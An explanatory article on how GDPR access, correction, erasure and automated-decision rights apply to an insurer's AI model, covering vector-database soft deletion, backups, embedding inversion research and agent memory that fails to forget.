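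The copy a person receives should include notes the assistant wrote itself, such as "Prefers brief replies". In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) said that a woman could use the right of access to obtain a credit profile a company had generated about her. A profile in an assistant's memory is hard to distinguish from that credit profile. Claims staff have rights too, and the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, notes that an access request may cover the prompts people type into an agent.

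The reply must also be intelligible. The customer would learn almost nothing from six lists of numbers, so the insurer should send the text of the chunks and explain that it has made them searchable. If her letter includes a neighbour's phone number, the insurer may need to mask it, but the CJEU has repeatedly said that a controller should not withhold everything to protect other people's rights.

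*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) examined how major online services responded when people asked for the data held about them. Nearly all of the services handled the process satisfactorily, but the amount of data they provided varied greatly. A prompt and polite reply can still be incomplete, and the person asking usually has no way of knowing what is missing.

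### Why similarity search misses things

Typing a customer's name into the assistant's own search won't find everything stored about her, because the search was built to return a few useful passages. If 40 passages concern her and the search returns ten, it leaves out at least 30.

Raising the limit helps, but the search is also approximate. Suppose it finds each relevant chunk with a probability of 95%. On average it misses 5% of 40, or two chunks. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 40 is

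$$0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$$

or about 13%. For a 95% chance of finding them all, the search would need to find each chunk with a probability of about 99.87%.

The misses probably aren't independent, since chunks from the same letter resemble one another and the search may miss them together. The average number of missed chunks stays at two, but the chance of a complete result could be well above 13%, with more chunks missing when the search fails. *RARE* (2026) measured a similar gap between finding most chunks and finding all of them. On legal documents, an OpenAI embedding model put 61% of the required chunks in the top ten, but it found every required chunk for only 37% of questions.

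A 95% recall figure for an HNSW index overstates how well a search by name finds the chunks about a customer. Recall measures only the share of the query's nearest neighbours that the index returns, and a chunk about the customer may not be one of them. Even if the insurer avoided the approximation by comparing her name with every embedding in the store, the search could still rank "she reported it on 3 March" below hundreds of other people's chunks.

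Embeddings don't represent names very well. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) attributes this to compressing a passage into one list of numbers, which preserves its general meaning but often blurs rare names and serial numbers. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) adds that embedding search works mainly for people and things that were common in the embedding model's training data, and few insurance customers were. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), AI-written descriptions of researchers scored an average similarity of 0.88 to the correct description when the model recognised the person and 0.80 when it didn't. The scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate real knowledge from invention. When an insurer searches for one customer's complaint about a burst pipe, another customer's might likewise score almost as high.

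The most dramatic result comes from a test called LIMIT, introduced in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025). The test has 50,000 one-sentence documents, each listing what a named person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?", each with exactly two correct documents (*Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, 2026). Embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into the top 100. However, LIMIT is deliberately hard, and its questions look for people by their tastes, whereas an access request starts from a name. The result shows that embedding search can fail badly on a simple task, but not how often it would fail in the insurer's store.

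Searching by policy number is probably worse. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could pick the right text when the answer depended on a number. The models averaged 54%, where guessing would score 50%, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that numbers with shared digits often get similar embeddings. A search for policy 4821 could therefore return records for policy 4812, and the insurer might send one customer another's data.

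### Better ways to find a person's data

The EDPS's risk management guidance (2025) points out that a controller must locate data before disclosing, correcting or erasing it. It recommends keeping metadata about where data came from and how it was prepared, and building retrieval tools that don't expose other people's records. The advice is mainly about training data, but it is easier to follow in a retrieval store.

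| Method | How the insurer uses it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person identifiers in metadata | It tags each chunk and memory with a customer number, then lists every entry with that number | People nobody tagged, such as the plumber |
| Exact text search | It searches all stored text for her name, address and policy number | Misspellings, nicknames, and passages that only say "she" |
| Links from source to chunk | It finds her letter in the claims file and follows the links to all six chunks | Documents nobody knew mentioned her, and memories without links |

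The best way to start looking for a customer's data is to search by an identifier, such as a customer number, provided the database lists every matching entry. A similarity search restricted to that number may still return only the ten closest matches. Tagging entries with identifiers creates a privacy risk because it makes the store easier to search by person, so the insurer should control who can use the tags.

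Links from a person's ID number find chunks that don't name her, and text search finds documents that nobody filed under that number. For names, keyword search is often better than embeddings. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) compared embeddings with BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. On queries about a single named thing, embeddings did worse than BM25 40% of the time and better 28% of the time. Embeddings did much better than BM25 on complex, abstract queries.

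Similarity search is still worth running last, to catch what the other methods missed. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that embeddings carry a substantial signal from names, and that initials, missing accents or "Last, First" order changed that signal only slightly. A simple text search misses those variations. Someone should check the results before the insurer sends them, because many will concern other people.

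The plumber's data is harder to find because he has no customer number and the letter may not name him. According to the EDPS, a controller doesn't have to store extra information just to answer requests, but it must act if the person supplies enough information to identify their data. The plumber could give the address and date of his visit.

### Correcting an entry

Suppose the claims file wrongly records that the customer reported the leak on 13 March, after the deadline, when she reported it on 3 March. A handler corrects the file, but the index still has a chunk with the old date, and the assistant's memory still says "reported late". The next search may fetch both dates. Embeddings represent numbers poorly, so the old and new chunks will have almost identical embeddings, and the search won't reliably rank the correct one higher.

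The insurer therefore has to reload the corrected file, remove the old chunk, rewrite the memory and clear any cached answers that repeat the error. It should then ask the assistant the question that produced the wrong answer. The AEPD says that agent memory should be up to date and free of contradictions, particularly if the agent uses it to make decisions about people.

Some errors should stay visible. If the customer put the wrong date in her own letter, the letter is still an accurate record of what she wrote. The insurer can add a correction beside it, preferably in the same chunk so that the model always receives both.

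A model can answer incorrectly even when the stored records are correct. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that when retrieved documents contradict what a model learned in training, the model may ignore them and repeat what it learned. It suggests instructing the model to answer only from the retrieved sources. It gives no figures, and Jeripity Venkata's tests suggest that the opposite problem is more common, since models nearly always accepted an unqualified statement in the prompt. The training data is also unlikely to include the date of one customer's leak. The warning matters more for public figures, about whom a model may have learned a lot.

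The EDPS gives an example in which an employer can't find the source of an error. An employee complains that a staff chatbot gives a false account of his career. The employer searches its data, finds nothing wrong and says it can't correct the error. The employee then sends the full conversation, including his prompts, and the employer reproduces the problem and adds an instruction that stops the chatbot repeating it. The instruction is a workaround, since the cause remains and a differently worded question might bring the error back. But the example shows why an operator should ask for the conversation before rejecting a request.

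### Explaining an automated decision

A customer whose insurer refused her claim may care more about the reason than about what the insurer stores. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, she can generally ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

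If the assistant refuses claims by itself, Article 22 very likely applies. The answer is less clear if a handler approves each refusal. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. The EDPS similarly tells institutions to consider whether a system's output decisively influences the final decision. Article 22 probably still applies to the insurer if a handler approves every recommendation without opening the file.

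The judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria explains what a company must tell a customer about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that she needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to check them against.

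The CJEU said that a woman whose credit was assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in terms she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. One suitable method is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

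That method suits a language model, which has no short formula to disclose. The insurer could tell the customer: "The assistant refused your claim because a file note said you reported the leak on 13 March. With a date of 3 March, it would have accepted the claim." To check this, the insurer has to rerun the case with the date changed. It should run each version several times, because the AEPD warns that agents can behave differently on the same input. If the assistant refuses 19 times out of 20 with 13 March and once out of 20 with 3 March, the explanation is well supported.

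Asking the assistant to explain its own refusal is a poor substitute for the account the CJEU requires of what the company actually did. The assistant will give a plausible reason, but that reason may not match what led to the decision.

The insurer might object that its prompts or fraud checks are trade secrets. Under the ruling, it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket rule that denies access to trade secrets.

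### What a list of retrieved passages explains

Many assistants show the passages they retrieved, and an insurer that logged those passages can send the customer the same list. The list shows which documents the system gave the model. If it includes a note with the wrong date, she can ask the insurer to correct it.

The list doesn't show her how the model used the passages. The model may have relied on one sentence in one of the five and ignored the other four. The Datenschutzkonferenz says that source references make the model's input traceable but don't make the model more transparent, and that nobody can trace why a chunk received its embedding. The insurer can report that a chunk scored 0.95 but can't explain much about why it did.

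The list also omits anything the search missed. If the assistant retrieved clause 4 but not the burst-pipe exception in clause 19, the refusal could be wrong even if every passage on the list is accurate. The customer would need the whole policy to notice the error. A reviewer can test whether the missing clause affected the refusal by adding it to the prompt and running the case again.

The list also omits anything the model learned in training. The Datenschutzkonferenz is concerned that a model may combine stored data about a person with information about them from its training, without any sign of this in the answer. The insurer can query the model about the customer with retrieval switched off, but a blank answer wouldn't prove that the model holds nothing about them. As the EDPS points out, a model's answers to the same request can vary, so no amount of questioning is guaranteed to extract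 everything it holds.

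## Erasing a record from a retrieval index and its copies

Suppose the dispute is over and the customer asks the insurer to delete her complaint letter. Deleting the file from the claims system removes one copy. The six chunks, their embeddings, two cached answers, some log lines and 30 nightly backups remain, and each disappears at a different time.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have a controller erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. The customer would probably rely on the first, that the insurer no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. The other grounds cover withdrawn consent, a successful objection, unlawful processing, a legal duty to erase, and data that an online service collected from a child with consent.

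There are also five exceptions: freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. An insurer will mostly use two of them. A law may require it to keep claims records for some years, or it may need the letter to defend itself in court. (A court can also order it to preserve data.)

An exception applies only "to the extent that processing is necessary". Storing the letter and making it searchable need separate justifications, so the insurer could have good grounds to keep the letter in a closed claims file in case the customer sues, but still have to erase the six chunks.

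While the insurer is deciding, it can restrict the data, which means keeping them but not using them. Soft deletion works well for this because the insurer can reverse it. The insurer has the usual one month to reply, which it can extend to three months if it explains the delay. The GDPR sets no number of days for the erasure itself.

Organisations often mishandle erasure requests. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, report that regulators found 205 violations of the right to be forgotten in the GDPR's first five years. In 41% of them, the organisation had misjudged whether the request was valid.

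### What regulators found in 2025

During 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) combines their findings. Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". That rating may be too high, because only 764 of the 7,943 controllers contacted replied, and some authorities made the questionnaire voluntary. About 70% of respondents received fewer than ten requests a year, so many of their procedures have had little use.

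Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers left backups out of erasure by default and gave no reason. Others waited for newer backups to overwrite the old ones. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is sometimes unwise, since an organisation hit by ransomware depends on an intact one. An organisation that leaves a backup unaltered for this reason should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. How long a copy may stay in a backup is still unsettled, and the EDPB says only that it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

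Another recurring problem was that controllers anonymised data instead of deleting them, often to keep them for statistics. Some only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which leaves people identifiable. An insurer could make this mistake by removing the customer's name from a chunk but keeping the old embedding, which was computed from text that included her name. The insurer would have to embed the edited text and delete the old embedding. Even then, the details of the leak might identify her.

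Some controllers considered an erasure request complete once they had closed the person's account, even though they kept the data. Soft deletion makes it easy to do the same in a vector database, because it marks a record as deleted without immediately removing it.

### From the delete command to the last copy

The Datenschutzkonferenz says that operators can delete a particular person's data from a vector database because its entries are directly addressable, and that ordinary procedures for expired retention periods work there too. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 deletion trials on five systems, and the deleted record was missing from the top 40 results every time. This supports the Datenschutzkonferenz's view only for what users see, because search results don't show what is still on the disk.

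When the insurer sends a delete command for the six chunks, a typical HNSW database only marks them as deleted. This takes almost no time, and the embeddings stay in the file.

The database keeps deleted entries because searches use their links to reach other entries. Suppose chunk X from the letter is the only link between chunks A and B, which belong to other customers. If the database removed X immediately, a search that reached A couldn't reach B. With soft deletion, the search still passes through X but omits it from the results.

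The data leave the live database when it runs compaction, a maintenance job that rewrites the files without the entries marked for deletion and repairs the links around them. A rebuild instead constructs a new graph from the surviving entries. Databases delay this work because it slows them down. Sun and colleagues cite tests in which immediate deletion slowed Redis and PostgreSQL, two widely used databases, by up to 20%.

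Other copies need attention as well:

- **Replicas.** A large database runs on several machines, and each has to apply the deletion. Mukkuzhi and colleagues waited at least two seconds for two of the systems they tested and five for a third. A machine that was offline has to catch up later.
- **Caches.** Deleting the letter doesn't clear the two stored answers. The insurer can find them if it recorded which chunks each answer used. If it didn't, it has to clear the whole cache. An embedding cache may hold six more copies of the embeddings. Model state saved by a supplier usually expires within a day.
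- **Source folders.** If the letter is still in the folder from which the insurer loads documents, the next load puts it back in the index.

Erasing the record from backups takes longest. Suppose the customer's request leads to a delete command on day 0 and compaction runs on day 7. Until then, every nightly backup of the database files includes the chunks marked for deletion.

| Day | Live database | Backups with the letter | Chunk copies in backups |
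|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marked as deleted, still on disk | 30 | 180 |
| 7 | Removed by compaction | 30 | 180 |
| 20 | Gone | 17 | 102 |
| 37 | Gone | 0 | 0 |

The last backup containing the letter dates from about day 7 and expires 30 days later, on about day 37. In general, the last copy survives for the time until compaction plus the time a backup is kept. It would expire on day 30 if compaction ran on day 0, and on day 60 if compaction ran on day 30.

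Day 37 falls after the one-month deadline for a reply. The insurer should therefore tell the customer that the letter is no longer in the live system and give the date the last backup expires.

Restoring a backup can undo the erasure. If the system fails on day 20 and the insurer restores a backup made two days before the delete command, the letter returns without its deletion mark and the assistant can find it again. The insurer needs a list of erased document numbers, stored outside the backups, so it can repeat the deletions before anyone uses the restored system.

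A hosting company may take much longer to erase a record. Sun and colleagues note that Google Cloud promises to erase all copies within 180 days of a request. An insurer that quotes its own 30-day backup period could be wrong by months about when the last copy will be erased, so it should get the host's period in writing.

### Copies in someone else's cache

In August 2024, a LinkedIn post claimed that OpenAI was training on private repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and exposing their contents. The security company Lasso investigated, and its *Wayback Copilot* (2025) explains that the repository in question had once been public. By then, GitHub returned a "not found" error for it, but Microsoft's search engine Bing still had the pages in its index. Microsoft's assistant Copilot could retrieve material from Bing's cache, including the contents of one of Lasso's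 private repositories.

Lasso (2025) counted more than 20,000 such repositories, affecting over 16,000 organisations, and more than 300 exposed passwords, keys and access tokens. It told Microsoft in November 2024, which restricted public access to Bing's cache in January 2025. Lasso sells protection against this kind of leak and the figures are its own, but its explanation is convincing. Copilot could reveal the code through a search cache without any model being trained on it.

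The owners had done what they could at the source, but that didn't remove a copy that another company had made. The only safe response to a leaked access key is to cancel it. For personal data, Article 17(2) requires a controller that made the data public to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased.

An insurer can have the same problem as Bing. If it indexes online reviews of plumbers and a reviewer takes one down, its assistant will keep quoting the review until the insurer checks the source again. The insurer should check its sources on a schedule and delete its copies of anything that has been removed. Restricting access to a copy, as Microsoft did, prevents some people from reading it but doesn't erase it.

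### Recovering text from soft-deleted embeddings

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested in *Ghost Vectors* how much someone could learn from entries after soft deletion. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into each of three systems and deleted 500. Then they bypassed the databases' normal interfaces and examined the files on disk.

The evidence is clearest for ChromaDB, whose files stayed the same size after the deletion. The researchers extracted all 500 deleted embeddings, practically unchanged. The HNSW index they used in FAISS has no delete function, so the embeddings they recovered there had never been removed. They couldn't read Weaviate's file format, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This suggests that Weaviate added deletion marks without removing any data, but it doesn't show what a later compaction would do.

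The researchers then ran Vec2Text, which reconstructs text by guessing and correcting, on deleted embeddings from several collections.

| Deleted records | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 computer-generated clinical records | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no dates of birth |
| 1,000 synthetic patient histories | Age and gender every time |
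| 100 real intensive-care notes | Almost nothing |

The result for real intensive-care notes is the best guide to how well messy professional writing can be reconstructed. Chakraborttii and colleagues scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Reconstructions of deleted Wikipedia articles scored 0.207, while those of the notes scored less than 0.01. Further training, mostly on medical transcripts, raised the score for the notes to 0.077. A better decoding method raised it to 0.232, but only on a subset of records the researchers had retained.

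In another experiment in the paper, the researchers added so much random noise to Wikipedia embeddings that nothing of the originals survived, and Vec2Text still produced text scoring 0.073. The 0.207 for Wikipedia is therefore a real but modest success. The 0.077 for medical notes may be little better than noise, although the noise score could be different for medical text.

Some of the recovered names certainly came from deleted entries. In one test, the researchers chose 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the live data, and the attack recovered something from nine of them. The attack also identified people from deleted photographs 99% of the time, by comparing the face embeddings of those photographs with those of other photographs still in the store.

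The paper says that an attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used. Its evidence is that the reconstructions were similar to the originals when measured with three other models, but the researchers used those models only to score text that the attack had already recovered. When they ran the attack on OpenAI embeddings, it scored 0.020. This result should give an insurer little reassurance, because Elaasar and Lopes retrained Vec2Text for an OpenAI model in less than three days.

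To recover a soft-deleted record, an attacker must be able to read the raw files. An employee of the hosting company could do this, as could someone who finds an unprotected storage folder or steals a backup, but not someone who can only put questions to the assistant. Anyone with the files can also read the live records, so the particular harm of soft deletion is to people who have been told their data are gone.

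ChromaDB keeps some of its records in SQLite, a small database program. According to the paper, SQLite's ordinary delete command leaves old content in the file until something overwrites it. If the insurer stored the chunks' text in SQLite, a thief might be able to read the customer's letter without Vec2Text.

### The legal standard for erasure

The EDPB's Guidelines 05/2019 do not require erasure to be "verifiable and irreversible" or to cover every storage layer, including backups, although Chakraborttii and colleagues say they do.

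The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) cover only search engines and requests to remove links from the results for a person's name. They state that delisting leaves the data in the search engine's index and cache, and that full erasure is required only in exceptional cases. The EDPB's factsheet *Search engine delisting* (June 2026) also distinguishes delisting from erasure.

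The paper's conclusion about soft deletion is still broadly right. Article 17 of the GDPR refers to erasure, and the accountability principle requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB's enforcement report recommends that controllers check that data has been erased and be able to prove it, though the recommendation isn't binding. The report also mentions Nowak (C-434/16), in which the Court of Justice described erasing examination scripts as destroying them.

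An insurer that marks a letter as deleted but never compacts the database would struggle to argue that it has erased the letter. Its case would be much stronger if it compacted the database within a week. The insurer also could not rely on the search engine guidelines to justify hiding the letter instead of erasing it. A search engine may keep a delisted page in its index partly because the public has an interest in finding the page through other searches, but the public has no such interest in finding a private complaint.

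### Whether the index keeps a trace of a deleted record

Compaction removes the embedding, but the letter's chunks had already influenced how their neighbours in the index were linked. Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that deleted records keep affecting searches through these links, and that an outsider can detect the effect by querying the system.

The researchers used 500 synthetic health records and chose 18 as targets. For each target, they found a query that returned it first, then averaged the embeddings of the top five results. After deleting the target, they ran the query again and measured how far the average had moved, which they call drift. They did this on three random builds of the index, making 54 comparisons in total.

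Deleting the target record caused a median drift of 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 for deleting another record from the same cluster of similar records and zero for no deletion. Deleting the target caused more drift in 53 of the 54 comparisons.

Simple arithmetic accounts for the higher figure. The first five results are the target *x* and four others. After the deletion, a new record *r* joins the same four. Only one of the five embeddings has changed, so

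$$\text{drift}=\frac{|r-x|}{5}$$

The drift formula has no term for the graph, so an exhaustive search that compared the query with every record, without using links, would give the same drift. In the paper's worked example, the embedding (0.5, 0.6) replaces (0.9, 0.2) in a list of three results, and the average moves by 0.188. The paper attributes this movement to old links, but no links enter the calculation.

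A drift of 0.1522 means that the target and its replacement were 0.761 apart. For embeddings of length 1, that is a cosine similarity of

$$1-\frac{0.761^2}{2}\approx 0.71$$

which is unremarkable for two similar health records.

The comparison with the other deleted record is also unfair, because the researchers always took that record from outside the top five, where deleting it would have no effect on an exact search. Deleting the second or third result would have been a better comparison. The 0.0412 is still puzzling, because exact search would have given zero. It might reflect a real effect from altered routes through the graph, but the researchers treat it as background and don't investigate it.

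The paper defines successful erasure as search results that look the same as if the record had never been in the index. In a test of possible remedies, the researchers rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted records, and the drift was again 0.1522, with the same margin of error.

The paper concludes that rebuilding doesn't work because it can't restore the layout the index would have had without the record. But an index built without the record has that layout, apart from the random choices made in any build. If ordinary deletion and a fresh build give the same figure, the deletion has passed the paper's test. On this measure, the study shows no trace of the deleted record.

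Mukkuzhi and colleagues propose restoring the old links, which reportedly cut the drift to 0.0012. By the formula above, the drift could be that low only if the new fifth result were almost identical to the deleted record or the system were still returning the record itself, and neither would indicate better erasure.

Someone who saved the results before a deletion can still compare them with later results and notice what is missing. With five queries, the researchers detected the change 61.1% of the time. But the person has to suspect which record to look for and has already seen its text, so they would learn that the insurer deleted the letter but nothing new about what it said.

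None of this rules out the possibility that deleted records leave a trace in an HNSW graph. Researchers could test for one by building two indexes with the same random choices, inserting and then deleting a record in only one of them, and comparing their results on the same queries.

### Comparing ways to delete

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose a version called epoch key rotation, in which each user has a separate key. When a user asks for erasure, the system encrypts that user's embeddings, destroys the key and produces a signed record of the erasure. In their tests, this took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and the attack recovered no personal details afterward.

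| Method | Cost | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion alone | Almost none | Readable data on disk and in each new backup | Searches return nothing |
| Compaction | Background work, and a wait until it runs | Older backups | A log entry and an inspection of the files |
| Full rebuild | 2.25 seconds in a small test, more for large stores | Older backups, and the old index file until someone destroys it | A new index whose input list omits the record |
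| Encryption at deletion | 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings | Older backups and scrambled entries in the graph | A signed record |
| Encryption from the start, one key per customer | Continuous key management | Nothing readable, if every copy of the key is gone | The key store's own records |

The paper's comparison underrates rebuilding. It gives a full rebuild the same recovery score as soft deletion because an attacker might have copied the files beforehand. But that attacker would also defeat key rotation, as the paper acknowledges in its limitations section. Both methods protect only against someone who steals the live files afterwards and has no earlier copy.

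Older backups are also a weakness, because the system encrypts the embeddings only when the customer asks for erasure, and by then 30 backups hold them in readable form. Encrypting the embeddings and throwing away the key at that point achieves much the same as overwriting them with random numbers.

Cryptographic erasure is far more useful if the insurer encrypts each customer's data with a separate key before making any backup. Destroying that key would then make all 180 chunk copies unreadable on day 0 without altering any backup. The EDPB seems open to this kind of result, since it lists replacing personal data in backups with random characters among the good practices it found.

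Encryption is harder to apply to the live index, because the database has to compare embeddings and can't do so while they are encrypted by ordinary methods. The insurer could leave the live index readable, rely on compaction there, and encrypt the backups with customer keys.

Erasure then depends on destroying the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues found that if the system stores its keys in SQLite, deleting one in the usual way only soft-deletes it, because the key remains recoverable from unused parts of the file. They recommend storing keys in special hardware or overwriting a key before deleting it. The insurer will also want backups of its keys, since losing one by accident destroys a customer's records. To erase a record, it has to track down and destroy those backups too.

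The signed record shows only that the insurer declared at a certain time that it had replaced a user's key. The old key may still exist, or someone may have copied the data earlier. An auditor would need to inspect the key store as well.

Speed is a weak reason to choose encryption for a store of moderate size. For 100,000 records, the paper estimates that key rotation takes about half a second and says this is 53 times faster than a rebuild, so a rebuild would take about half a minute. An insurer could run one every night. With tens of millions of records, a nightly rebuild takes a lot of computation, and compaction makes more sense. Key rotation doesn't remove the need to rebuild or compact the index, because the scrambled entries stay in the graph and make searches less accurate. In the tests, searches found only 90.4% of the ten nearest neighbours.

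The insurer can check whichever method it chooses with a dummy letter containing an invented name. It loads the letter, waits for a nightly backup and then deletes the letter. After day 7, an engineer reads the raw index files, as *Ghost Vectors* did, and looks for the dummy's embeddings. After day 37, the engineer restores the oldest backup on a separate machine and looks again.

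## Erasing what an agent has remembered

An insurer that erases a customer's letter from its document store also has to erase any memories the assistant derived from it, such as a one-line summary. Otherwise, the assistant may still treat her as someone with a disputed claim, even after the last backup of the letter has expired.

Agents keep rewriting their memories, merging entries and passing some to other agents. Lin and colleagues list the places where one remembered item can leave derivatives, including conversation logs, summaries, indexes, general lessons, stores shared between agents and audit records.

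### How one letter becomes several memories

Suppose the insurer's agents have written six memories that depend on the letter:

```
letter → summary → profile → fraud team's copy
letter → warning about the old mill house
summary + three other customers' summaries → weekly note
letter + 300 other claims → rule about plumbers' reports
```

The customer's request affects each of them differently.

| Memory | What the insurer should do |
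|---|---|
| Summary: "Disputes refusal of water-damage claim" | Delete it, because the letter was its only source |
| Warning: "Be careful with claims from the old mill house" | Delete it, for the same reason |
| Profile: "Renewed in March, prefers email, disputing a claim" | Regenerate it from the renewal chat |
| Fraud team's copy of the profile | Delete it and send the new profile |
| Weekly note: "Four refusals disputed, one at the old mill house" | Rewrite it from the other three summaries |
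| Rule: "Ask for a plumber's report in burst-pipe complaints" | Keep it, if the agent would have written it without her letter |

The insurer can trace this chain only if its software recorded what each agent was reading when it wrote each memory. The AEPD recommends a catalogue of agent memory that lets staff search and erase entries, with limits on how agents may use an entry and a log of who accessed it. Its general advice on data catalogues adds lineage, a record of what each item came from. Without that record, the catalogue would show the profile but not its connection to the letter.

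### Deleting only the original

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator deletes a message but leaves the summary made from it. They gave an agent a made-up secret code, built a summary, then deleted the message. A matching agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked once for the code, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B gave it exactly in 68% of 200 cases, while the matching agent never did.

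The summary in this test was the original records joined together, so in most cases the model's prompt contained the code word for word. The result confirms that a model can retrieve a secret from a leftover copy, but doesn't show how often a real summary would preserve one. A second test is more informative. Memory held only the code's separate parts and a rule for combining them, and three models still rebuilt the full code in 62% to 99% of cases.

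Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B take notes on each session in the form of summaries and facts. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched everything that a thief with the files and current encryption keys could read. Even after they made the original messages completely unreadable, 67 of the 71 secrets leaked through the model's notes. The notes contained the exact secret in 60 of those cases, and in the other seven they revealed its subject or enough to pick it out from a list of 100 candidates. The key rotation that Chakraborttii and colleagues proposed for deleted embeddings also left 67 secrets exposed, because it doesn't affect the model's notes.

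A note-taker would probably copy a door code exactly, and larger models may copy such details more or less often than smaller ones. But an insurer's agent takes notes to keep specific details, so the insurer should assume those details will remain in the notes after the message is deleted.

Ameur and colleagues also tested the deletion function of mem0, a widely used open-source memory program. They searched for memories on each topic to be forgotten and deleted every match. No live memory then contained any of the three secrets, but all three were still on disk, partly because mem0 is designed to keep the text of deleted memories in a history database.

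### Asking the agent to forget

Many people will type "please forget that" into an insurer's chat. Article 17 of the GDPR doesn't require a particular form, so the insurer may have to treat such a message as an erasure request, though its software may not act on it.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested six memory systems, with up to three language models, on 135 requests to forget placed in 50 AI-written conversations. The best combination of system and model fully satisfied two requests (1.5%), and most combinations satisfied none.

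That pass mark is very strict. A system had to report the fact as gone, withstand five kinds of trick question, learn a new fact of the same type and still recall unrelated ones. It could therefore fail because of an ordinary lapse of memory. Even on direct questions about the forgotten facts alone, the memory systems scored only between 7% and 41%.

Most of the deletion requests never reached the stored data. The simplest system had no way to delete anything and saved each request as another passage, so "forget my address on Mill Lane" would become another record of the address. LangMem, a memory toolkit, could delete data, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it also removed facts that nobody had asked it to remove, including a street address. It then answered only 20% of questions about unrelated facts correctly, compared with 74% when it used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same memory software can therefore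 behave very differently when an operator changes the model.

Replacing a fact worked better than removing one. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in the store, and trick questions got systems to reveal it, so a customer who corrects her address hasn't necessarily erased the old one.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, demonstrated similar problems in consumer products.

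| Product | What the user can delete | What happened in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A whole conversation or a saved memory, but not a single prompt | The user asked it to forget a fact, and the fact reappeared in the next exchange |
| Copilot | A whole conversation or a saved memory | The user removed the saved memory, and Copilot used the fact again from the chat history |
| Gemini | A whole conversation or a single prompt | The user deleted the prompts that mentioned a city, and the remaining replies still revealed it |

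These are single examples, so they don't give failure rates, and the companies may change the products. They suggest that someone using ChatGPT or Copilot should delete both the saved memory and every chat that mentions the fact. According to Ohrimenko, OpenAI warns that removing information may require deleting the chats where the user shared or referred to it. The examples cover what the assistant can still use, but not how long each company keeps deleted data on its servers. An organisation buying one of these products should have that period stated in its contract.

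An operator that runs its own agent can route typed requests to a proper deletion procedure. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user every entry the system is about to remove, including derived ones, with the reason for each, and asking for confirmation. That would catch some of LangMem's mistakes before they took effect.

### Deleting everything derived from the original

To delete the derived memories, the operator first has to find them. One way is to look for entries that resemble the deleted text. Ohrimenko compared this with following provenance, the record of where each entry came from. The test used 20 invented people, who each asked for one fact to be forgotten. Before deletion, both systems answered every question correctly.

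With a fairly loose similarity threshold, the system could still answer 9% of questions about the facts it was meant to forget, and its accuracy on the facts it should have kept fell to 86%. When the threshold was loosened until the system forgot as much as it did with the provenance method, that accuracy fell to 25.8%. The provenance method did much better in a larger test with 100 people, where the system could still answer questions about only 2.5% of the facts it was meant to forget, and the other facts were unaffected.

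Provenance tracking misses connections between things the user said separately. If someone says "I live in Paris" and later mentions running beside the Seine, the second message doesn't derive from the first, but it still reveals the city.

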